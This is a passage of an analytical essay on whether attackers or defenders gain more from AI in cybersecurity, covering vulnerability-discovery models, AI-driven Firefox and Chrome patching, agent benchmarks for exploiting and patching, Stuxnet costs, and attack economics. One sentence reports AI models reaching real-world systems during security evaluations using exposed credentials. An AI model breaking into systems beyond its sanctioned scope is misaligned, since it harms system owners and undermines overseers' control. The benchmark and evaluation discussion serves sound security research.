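Ukraine's experience is therefore evidence that a complex system can lose an important part without collapsing. It also shows that a determined attacker can exhaust the capacity for repair. It doesn't show which side has the cost advantage, because that would require comparing what Russia spent on the attacks with what Ukraine and its allies spent on protection, repair and spare capacity.

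### What makes one hit enough

The entropy argument fails at the step from "there are more broken arrangements than working ones" to "attacking takes less effort than protecting". The number of broken arrangements affects what random change will do, but it is not a useful measure of the effort needed to cause deliberate damage. A defender can make the easiest attack harder without changing that number.

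The fragility argument holds in a narrower form, because some systems have parts they can't work without. These parts give attackers an advantage if three conditions are met. The attacker must be able to identify and reach such a part. The defender must have no practical way to shield the vulnerable parts together. And the attacker must be able to strike again before the damage is repaired, or the loss must be irreversible. The argument's broader claim, that damage to any one part may stop the whole, is false of many organisms, food webs and grids.

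Persson and Savulescu's example of a driver who plows into a crowd meets all of these conditions. Pedestrians are easy to reach, nothing shields them, and nobody can bring them back to life. A row of steel posts along the curb changes only one of these conditions, but it protects everyone behind it, even though they are as fragile as before.

When a loss is irreversible, the defender can't recover and try again, though the first attack still takes as many resources. If protection stops 99% of attacks and there are 100 attempts, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, just as it was for the system with 100 necessary parts. For a substation that crews can fix in a day, the expected result is one day without power. For a person or a species, it is a 63% chance of permanent loss. Persson and Savulescu quote MacAskill's point that we can later change our minds about preserving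 something but can't get it back once we let it be destroyed.

Preparation can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible loss repairable. A company that keeps copies of its files in several separate places can restore them after an attack unless the attacker destroys every copy. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but a spare power plant is very expensive, and people who are killed can't be replaced from a backup.

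## Can defenders find and close most software flaws?

Good backups let a company recover from an attack, but it would be better to keep the attacker out. Anderson's contest between Paddy and Brian suggested that defenders can't do this for large programs, because there are far more flaws than they can ever find. That conclusion depends on the number of flaws and how fast each side finds them, and AI has made finding them much faster.

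### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled this kind of contest. An attacker and a defender search the same software, and the defender patches every vulnerability it finds. The attacker gets a zero-day only by finding one that the defender has missed. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in the software, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker's and the defender's efforts turn up. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

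E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

Anderson's printed totals are N = 1,000,000, A = 1 and D = 100,000, so Paddy can expect 0.9 zero-days. The table shows what happens if better tools multiply both sides' efforts by the same factor.

| Both efforts multiplied by | Paddy finds | Brian finds | Paddy's expected zero-days |
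|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 900,000 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The extra effort helps Paddy at first, because he finds more bugs and Brian still misses most of them. Paddy does best when Brian has found half. After that, he loses more from Brian's searching than he gains from his own, and once Brian has found every bug, Paddy has no zero-days left. If we correct Anderson's arithmetic, so that Brian starts out having found 10,000 bugs, Paddy's peak comes later and is higher. He can then expect 25 zero-days when both sides work 50 times as hard, and none when they work 100 times as hard.

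In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated tools for finding flaws. Other things being equal, they expected such tools to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, if defenders could eventually find flaws faster than programmers added them.

However, a balance that is moving toward defense can still favor offense. To expect one zero-day, an attacker has to find

N ÷ (N − D)

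flaws. If Brian has found 900,000 of the million, that is only ten. If he has found 999,000, it is 1,000, still about a thousandth of what Brian had to find. If each flaw costs both sides the same to find, the attacker keeps the cost advantage until only about one flaw is left. But Paddy finds one bug a year, so finding 1,000 would take him a thousand years. Defenders can therefore put an attack out of reach of most attackers long before offense stops being dominant.

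### Four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to make extra spending help the attacker first and the defender later, in software or any other kind of conflict:

1. Where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, an attack on that point achieves almost nothing. In software, this means that a flaw is useless to an attacker once the defender knows about it.
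2. With enough spending, the defender can reach saturation and cover every point this fully.
3. With less spending, the defender will probably leave at least one point that the attacker covers much better.
4. The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the saturation condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, an average of one missile gets through when 10 are fired against 10 interceptors, and 100 get through when 1,000 are fired against 1,000. To prevent this, defenders would have to fill every path to the target with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt they could, because the interceptors would interfere with each other. So more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

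Saturation is easier to imagine in software, where a patch doesn't get in the way of other patches. Some software also requires an attacker to succeed at several points. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, says in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that attackers generally need a series of flaws to get through the browser's several layers of protection. Suppose there are three layers, defenders have found 90% of the flaws in each, and an attacker finds one flaw per layer. The chance that the defenders have missed all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, compared with one in ten if a single flaw were enough.

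### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The formula assumes that what one side finds is unrelated to what the other side finds. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. In the extreme case, where both sides find flaws in the same order, Paddy would lose the advantage of needing only one gap. His one bug would always be among Brian's 100,000, and he would get a zero-day only by finding more bugs than Brian did.

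People who use the same software run into the same bugs. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* mentions a study of IBM mainframes, which reported that the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. But attackers who want zero-days have good reason to search where others haven't.

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one. If so, fixing it does little to reduce the attacker's supply. The best-known data on this comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits (working ways to use a zero-day) that a private group had kept. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, and that a zero-day lasts almost seven years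 on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this the most sophisticated analysis at the time, though not conclusive. All the zero-days came from one skilled group, which may have been good at finding flaws that nobody else would notice.

AI may increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people using their own methods do. Two teams that use the same AI model to search the same program will probably find similar flaws. But an attacker with a better model could still find flaws that the defender's model can't.

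### Does the supply run out?

The model also assumes that each hour of searching turns up as many flaws as the last, until none remain. In practice, testers find the easy ones first. Anderson's paper on open and closed systems uses a formula for what happens next. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance that another test will reveal a security flaw is about

K ÷ t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. If defenders double their testing, the next flaw takes twice as long to find, for attackers as well as for them. But the supply never runs out, because there are always some flaws so obscure that nobody has come across them yet.

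On this model, a tool that makes every flaw ten times easier to find may help neither side. Attackers get ten times as much from each hour of searching. But if defenders have used the tool too, they have already removed the flaws it makes easy to find, and the remaining ones are ten times as obscure, so the effects cancel out. Attackers would benefit only until defenders caught up, though that period could still be dangerous.

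Anderson also cites an engineering rule that software can't be expected to run for 100,000 hours between failures unless it has had at least 100,000 hours of testing. By that rule, an attacker who tests as well as the defenders would need no more hours to find the next flaw than the defenders have already spent testing. That advantage would be enough for offense to dominate, but it is much smaller than Paddy's advantage over Brian.

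The historical evidence suggests that the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks slowly. Rescorla examined public records of vulnerabilities and couldn't rule out that people go on finding them in a given program at a constant rate for years. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied one operating system, OpenBSD, over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been there since before that period. People did find these old flaws less often as time went on, as expected if the supply was running out. But finding half of them took at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers are known for being unusually careful about security.

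Neither study could measure what share of the flaws people had found, because nobody knew the total. The total is known when organizers plant the flaws themselves, as the US defense research agency DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source software and wrote patches without human help. The systems found 54 planted flaws, a large majority of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. The average cost per task was about $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but at that price defenders could search far more code than they could pay experts to read.

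### Firefox in 2026

The best-documented attempt to find nearly all the flaws in a large program is the work on Firefox. Over two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about the browser. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Anthropic then let Mozilla use Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had not released to the public. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that an ordinary action, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, so some of the 271 may not be usable for breaking into a computer.

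Altogether, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla's own staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models, and a third by other means.

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), the company concedes that attackers have had the advantage until now, for the reason Anderson gave. But it argues that this is about to change because "the defects are finite" and defenders will be able to find them all. The argument is roughly this:

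1. Older automated tools miss some flaws that experts can find by reasoning about the code.
2. Expert time is scarce, so defenders can't examine everything this way, but an attacker can spend months of it looking for a single flaw.
3. Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that human experts find, and does so cheaply.
4. It has found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so there is probably no hidden supply of flaws that only a still better AI could discover.
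5. Therefore defenders can find all the flaws, and attackers will lose their advantage.

The number of flaws is finite, but so were Brian's million bugs, and defenders still need the resources to find nearly all of them. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because defenders can't tell from the flaws a model finds what it has missed. Mozilla expects no such surprises because its engineers built Firefox in separate modules that people can understand. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

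### Later counts

If the supply of flaws were nearly exhausted, later Firefox releases should have had fewer to fix. Mozilla listed 76 vulnerabilities in late September (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167, of which 108 were high severity (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Two weeks later, Firefox 160 fixed 99 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026).

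These figures are hard to compare with April's. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many bugs found by its own staff under one public entry, and now lists each separately. Since September it has also released new versions more often, so each covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts aren't a reliable measure of security. Even so, Mozilla had clearly not run out of flaws to fix, since the two releases from October 27 to November 10 fixed 266 between them, about ten times as many as it fixed in a typical month of 2025.

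In November OpenAI said that a different model, its GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla didn't know about, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in code added after April. The rest were flaws that Mythos Preview and everyone else had missed.

Google's Chrome browser has had a similar surge. Android Authority reported that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. One bug that Google found with AI in early 2026 had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. The first release of Chrome 149, in June, fixed 429 flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026), while Google (2026) listed 327 for Chrome 152 in August. This is a slight hint of a decline, but two releases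 are too few to establish a trend.

A count of fixes rises when people search harder, even if fewer flaws remain. The overlap between two searches would be more informative. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program, a second team working independently finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at

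200 × 100 ÷ 50 = 400

If the teams tend to find the same flaws, the true total is higher. GPT-6 Cyber's 81 flaws can't be used this way, because Mozilla had already fixed the ones Mythos Preview found. But Mozilla could run a new model on the version of Firefox from before the April fixes and see how many of the 271 it rediscovered.

### A head start for defenders

Mozilla could search Firefox with Mythos Preview before most attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic had limited the model to a few organizations, mainly through Project Glasswing, a group of large technology companies that use it for defense. Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026) explains that Mozilla isn't a member and got access because it already worked with Anthropic. The restriction matters because attackers could use the model too. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that it can carry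 out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a head start for defenders raises D while A stays the same. If Brian, the defender, finds 900,000 bugs instead of 100,000 and Paddy, the attacker, still finds one, Paddy's expected zero-days fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The head start lets defenders skip the stage in which better tools help attackers more. The benefit can outlast the head start because fixed flaws stay fixed. But once attackers get similar tools, they can search much more effectively than before for any flaws the defenders haven't found.

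### New code brings new flaws

The model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, but real programs change all the time. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a fifth of those present each month. The number of flaws will settle at 500, because a fifth of 500 is 100. If AI doubles the share that defenders find and fix but also doubles the number that programmers add, the total will still settle at 500.

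Mozilla raises the possibility, in a footnote to its April announcement, that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs could become harder to find at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. To avoid this, Mozilla wants to keep important software simple enough for people to follow. It also plans to have AI check changes to Firefox as programmers make them.

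Google has reduced the number of new flaws in Android, its operating system for phones, by changing the language that programmers use. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Languages such as C and C++ allow these errors, while "memory-safe" languages such as Rust prevent almost all of them. Around 2019, Google began to write more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

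Google achieved this without rewriting the old code. Its engineers estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people have had time to find and fix them. Most of the risk was in the new code, so changing how people wrote it was enough to bring down the total. In 2025 Google reported that Android's Rust code had about 1,000 times fewer memory errors per line than its C and C++ code.

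This is much like the improved compiler that Anderson imagined, which removed a whole class of bugs at once. But programmers can still make other mistakes in a memory-safe language, such as showing a file to the wrong user. Mozilla, which uses Rust in Firefox, says that the language prevents only some types of vulnerability, though very common ones, and that the company can't stop all other work to replace decades of C++.

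### Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone yet

In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, somebody must also assess the flaw, write a fix and release an update, and then each user has to install it. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes these steps for Chrome, where users install the update by restarting the browser.

Discovering a flaw can make things worse for people who don't update. A flaw that nobody knew about was harmless, but attackers can learn about it from the published fix. Chrome's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before most users have received it. HotHardware reports that Google is testing twice-weekly releases to shorten that delay. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to give users time to update.

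Browsers update easily, but many organizations are slow to install patches for other software, and the makers of some older routers, cameras and industrial machines no longer release any. If 2% of 100 million devices never get another update, two million will stay vulnerable, and defenders can't reach saturation on them just by finding flaws.

### Who has a hundred engineers?

Firefox is also unusually well maintained. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort in the spring. By November Mozilla was spending 27% of Firefox's engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Mozilla could do this partly because OpenAI and Anthropic let it use their best models for free.

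A volunteer who maintains a small program alone has no such resources. If checking and fixing each flaw took a day, 271 flaws would take one person more than a year of working days. Bad reports used to make this worse, because a plausible but mistaken report takes almost no effort to produce and a lot of time to check. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the internet security nonprofit ISRG, Josh Aas writes that AI-generated reports were often worthless in 2025 but usually describe a real bug now. Aas doesn't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

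Early figures suggest that many maintainers can't keep up. Anthropic searched 23,000 open-source projects and identified 6,200 serious vulnerabilities, but had seen only about 100 patches, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, a summary of security news. Some of the other fixes may have been in progress. But if a project can't fix flaws any faster than before, better search tools mostly help its attackers. If Paddy finds ten times as many bugs while Brian can still deal with only 100,000, Paddy can expect nine zero-days, whereas he would have none if Brian had kept pace.

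## What do real cyberattacks cost, and who wins?

A flaw causes no harm until someone exploits it, and breaking in is only part of an attack. An intruder also has to choose a target, avoid detection, and turn access into money, information or damage. To judge who wins, we need to know what both sides spend and what attackers gain, but such figures are scarce and vary widely. Andrew Lohn points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that estimates of an offensive operation's cost differ by six orders of magnitude, the difference between $1,000 and $1 billion.

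### The bill for Stuxnet

Slayton made one of the few attempts to work out both sides' costs for a real operation, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment with Stuxnet. She estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran probably only tens of millions on defense. Smythe, citing her article, puts the attackers' total at about $300 million over six years.

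Skilled labor made up most of the cost on both sides. According to Slayton's policy brief for the Belfer Center, the attackers' big expense was intelligence. They needed to know, for example, exactly how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges.

Slayton reconstructed the costs afterward and says her figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which also cost money. She did the analysis largely to show how uncertain any such estimate is.

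Other estimates of Stuxnet's cost are much higher and much lower. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) says the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported a development cost of $1 billion after a two-year investigation. Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky, doubted that figure and suggested $20 million, according to a news article quoted in a reader's comment on Cluley's *Stuxnet*. The table compares all three figures with an assumed $30 million for Iran's defense, which is within Slayton's range.

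| Attackers' cost | Iran's cost (assumed) | Iran's cost ÷ attackers' cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (Raiu) | $30 million | 1.5 |
| $300 million (Smythe, from Slayton) | $30 million | 0.1 |
| $1 billion (De Volkskrant) | $30 million | 0.03 |

Raiu's figure would reverse Slayton's conclusion, because a ratio above 1 means the attackers spent less than Iran. But Raiu estimated the cost of creating the program, which may leave out much of the spying that Slayton considers the main expense.

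The ratio-for-success depends on the least that the attackers could have spent, so the last column only approximates it. Governments working in secret may have paid more than they had to. It's also unclear how far Stuxnet succeeded. Slayton thinks it delayed Iran's program by less than three months. Smythe gives a delay of one to two years and says that Stuxnet shut down 984 centrifuges, about 30% of Iran's capacity. But Smythe also says that Iran may have made up the lost production by overworking the others.

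Whether the attack was worth its price depends on how much the attackers valued the delay. Slayton estimates that each side valued the fate of Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. She notes that both the United States and Iran gave up revenue over it. At that rate, even a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion to the attackers, or eight times what Smythe says they spent.

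This creates a difficulty for Slayton's preferred measure, which compares each side's benefit minus its cost. If a full year's value was at stake, the figures in billions of dollars are

Attackers: 10 − 0.3 = 9.7

Iran: 10 − 0.03 = 9.97

The two results are almost equal, even though one side spent ten times as much as the other. The finding that Stuxnet favored the defender therefore comes from the costs alone. Slayton concludes that leaders on both sides were unlikely to have focused on costs.

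Stuxnet is also weak evidence about ordinary attacks. Smythe cites a count of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 40 did significant damage to networks or systems, and none killed anyone.

### Keeping score for everyone

Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* lists several levels at which people measure the offense-defense balance in computing, from one system facing one threat to every attacker and defender in cyberspace. The widest level matters because one operation can harm thousands of organizations at once, which a study of a single pair of opponents would miss.

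Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, propose a way to keep score at the widest level. They define winning as shifting advantages away from attackers and making the change last. They then ask what we would expect to see if that were happening:

- **Threat:** Attackers can no longer rely on easy methods such as stolen passwords. Victims catch them sooner, and their profits fall.
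- **Vulnerability:** Flaws become less severe and harder to exploit, and users install patches faster.
- **Consequence:** There are fewer incidents, smaller losses and fewer catastrophes.

Google observed attackers using 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Attackers might have become more capable, or faster patching might have made older flaws useless to them. Healey and Jain find some support for the second explanation. The total number of flaws that attackers actively exploit has been fairly steady since 2017, while the share that were zero-days rose from about 62% in 2020 to 70% in 2023.

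Healey and Jain rely on figures that companies publish. Mandiant investigates break-ins, Veracode and Cobalt test customers' software and systems, Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments, and Cyentia analyzes records of security incidents. The table gives some of these figures, with a likely source of bias in each.

| Measure | Change | Compiled by | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and eject an intruder | Over 400 days in 2011, about 12 recently | Mandiant | Covers only break-ins that somebody eventually found |
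| Time from disclosure of a flaw to attack | 63 days in 2018, 5 in 2023 | Google | Leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked |
| Median time to fix a serious flaw | 112 days in 2017, 37 recently | Cobalt | Customers who pay for tests probably take more care than most |
| Applications free of the most critical types of web flaw | 32% in 2020, 52% in 2025 | Veracode | Same problem as Cobalt |
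| Ransomware gangs' total revenue | Fell 35% in 2024 | Chainalysis | Misses payments it can't trace |
| Median loss per incident | 15.2 times as high as in 2008 | Cyentia | Depends on which incidents firms report |

(Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

In an email quoted in Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Healey argued that trends matter more than specifics. That is a reasonable defense of imperfect data, since a constant bias doesn't affect the trend, but some biases change over time. Ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand payment, so more ransomware would shorten detection times even if nobody got better at detection. Mandiant's data still shows an improvement in detection times after allowing for this, but IBM's data shows a much smaller one.

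Healey and Jain also count the fall from 63 days to five as a good sign, because quicker patching may be forcing attackers to hurry. But the fall hurts organizations that patch no faster than before. Cobalt's customers take a median of 37 days to fix a serious flaw. These aren't the same flaws as in Google's data, but the gap suggests that many organizations remain exposed after attacks begin.

The figures for threats and vulnerabilities mostly improved, but those for consequences were mixed or worse. According to Cyentia, a typical firm is 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as in 2008. Multiplying that by the rise in the median loss gives

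3.7 × 15.2 ≈ 56

so a typical firm's expected losses may have risen more than fiftyfold. This is only a rough guide, because a median ignores how large the worst losses are. Losses can also grow while defenses improve, because firms now depend on computers for more of their business. Ransomware is a partial exception to the gloomy trend. Chainalysis found that gangs earned less in 2024 even though they attacked more victims, because fewer victims paid.

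### AI agents on both sides

Healey and Jain's data ends in mid-2025, before AI models were finding hundreds of browser flaws. Researchers have begun to compare attack and defense more directly by having AI agents attack and defend the same software. These agents can run programs and act on the results.

*BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested agents on 25 real software systems containing 40 known flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, an agent had to find a flaw without being told where to look. In the Exploit task, it received a description of a flaw and had to produce a working attack. In the Patch task, it had to repair a flaw so that the known attack failed and the software still worked. Each agent had up to three attempts.

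| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o4-mini model | 32.5% | 90% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |

These three commercial agents were much better at patching than at exploiting. Simpler agents built by the researchers were more balanced, and one of them had the highest Exploit score, 67.5%. But defenders can't patch a flaw they don't know about, and no agent scored above 12.5% on Detect.

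A higher score for patching doesn't mean that the defender would win. Suppose a system has all 40 flaws and the defender patches 90% of them, leaving four. If an attacker has a 47.5% chance of exploiting each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one attack works is

1 − 0.525⁴ ≈ 92%

This is the attack-surface argument again. It assumes that the attacker can find the four remaining flaws and that one success is enough.

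AI agents did better at attack than defense on a newer test, EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026. It uses 120 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% at exploiting the flaws, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Agents did less well at finding every flaw or repairing one without breaking the contract. OpenAI suggested that attacking was easier because the agent had an explicit goal, which was to keep trying until it had drained the funds.

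Neither benchmark measures the offense-defense balance, because that would require comparing what each side spends to reach its goal. The tests also leave out both the people who watch for intruders and the delay before users install a patch.

### A wrong move on a live system

In BountyBench, an agent's patch either passes the tests or fails them. Real defenders seldom get such a clear answer, according to Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon made the case in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. As Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported for the news site The Record, the argument is roughly this:

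1. Attackers can easily tell when they have succeeded, because their exploit works or their malware makes contact with them. Automated tools handle clear signals like these well.
2. Defensive work doesn't always have a clear point at which it has succeeded.
3. A failed attack may simply fail, but defenders act on the live systems that they are trying to protect. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the very disruption they wanted to prevent.
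4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
5. So defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, and AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defenses struggle to keep up.

If a company lets an agent make 1,000 changes to its network each month and 99.9% of them are harmless, it can still expect one harmful change a month. An attacker may be delighted with an agent that succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. Chismon writes that to some directors, a botched defense that shut down their systems would look much like an attack, except that the board can't call an attacker to complain.

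The argument is strongest for changes to running systems. It is weaker for finding flaws and writing patches, because defenders can do both on a copy, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Attackers don't always get a clear signal either. Stuxnet's makers needed to know how their code would affect centrifuges, and one mistake may expose an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

Lohn's paper lists nine arguments for an offensive advantage, including the need for reliability and the burden of bureaucracy. It also lists nine for a defensive advantage, including that defenders decide how to lay out their networks and can watch what happens on them. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense.

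Chismon doesn't think defenders should avoid AI. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing threat reports. Reversibility partly addresses the objection, because a company can let an agent make many more changes if staff can undo a bad firewall rule within a minute.

The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system that is meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in an early British trial, flaws that AI found in public code still had to go through a process of prioritization, review and repair designed around people. Work may pile up at that stage.

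### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defense within months. Martin reported that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

One explanation is that attackers never lacked flaws to exploit. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a limited supply of skilled people has held down the number of attacks, because there were always more vulnerable organizations than attackers had time for. The number of flaws under active attack has been steady since 2017, which fits this view. If it is right, finding thousands more flaws would have little effect on the number of attacks, but agents that could do the rest of an attacker's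 work would raise it greatly.

In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords or other credentials, which patching wouldn't have stopped.

Another explanation is that defenders fixed the new flaws before attackers could use them, in which case attacks may stay low. A third is that the reports are late, since victims take time to discover a break-in and more time to report it. The rise would then show up eventually.

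The NCSC's warnings have since become more urgent. In November it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which gives advice on AI-driven attacks, and in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Better tools for attackers make a surge more likely, but these warnings are about capability and don't show how many attacks have succeeded.

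### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders and attackers publicly raced each other over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web.

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But there were still no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

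The attackers therefore had a working method within five days of the release, about the same as Google's average for 2023. Defenders had so far avoided the feared outcome, but five days is a short time to judge by, and some victims might not yet have noticed an intruder. It's also hard to say how much quick patching, the precautions, and attackers' other priorities each contributed.

The precautions support Chismon's point that defense can be disruptive, because a website that limits access to keep attackers out loses some of what it was trying to protect. In this case, though, the owners chose the disruption and could end it when they were ready, which they couldn't have done with a successful attack.

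### Targets that used to be too much trouble

Many organizations are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (which requires more than a password to log in), and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. In 2023, attacks on a newly disclosed flaw came after an average of five days, so even a two-week deadline can be too slow.

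Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have seemed rational. Criminals attack for profit, so they leave a company alone unless

p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is what a successful attack would earn, and C is what the attempt costs. Suppose criminals have a 10% chance of extracting $50,000 from a small company. The attempt is worth $5,000 to them on average, so they won't bother if it takes $8,000 worth of skilled labor. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the company becomes a profitable target, even though its defenses are no worse than before.

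If the company responds with better security that lowers the criminals' chance of success to 1%, the attempt is worth only $500 and they lose money again. But Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest only after suffering substantial damage, because companies have tended to increase security spending after an attack. Firms also don't pay for all the harm when customers' data leaks. And Murphy and Stone warn that matching today's best defenders won't be enough, since AI will also let attackers develop exploits sooner.

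Fear of arrest has restrained attackers too. Investigators often identify them from human habits, such as reusing the same malware or designing exploits in a familiar way. If AI does more of the work, attackers may leave fewer of these clues.

The NCSC's first chief executive told Computer Weekly that companies generally try to behave rationally, but worried that new actors were gaining access to powerful cyber capabilities. Rational companies should spend more as attacks become more likely, which is the adjustment Tabarrok expects. However, replacing old systems takes years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. The agency expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

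Some small organizations can get better protection without hiring experts, by running their services on a large company's infrastructure or using devices that update themselves. But the gap in security between large and small firms had already widened before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. According to the Cyentia data that Healey and Jain report, the largest companies are a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely.

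## Does protection keep up with biological threats?

A vaccine is somewhat like a software patch in that someone has to design and test it, and it mainly protects the people who receive it. But nobody can vaccinate eight billion people overnight or bring back those who die waiting. For such reasons, many writers think attackers have their clearest advantage in biology.

### A threat that copies itself

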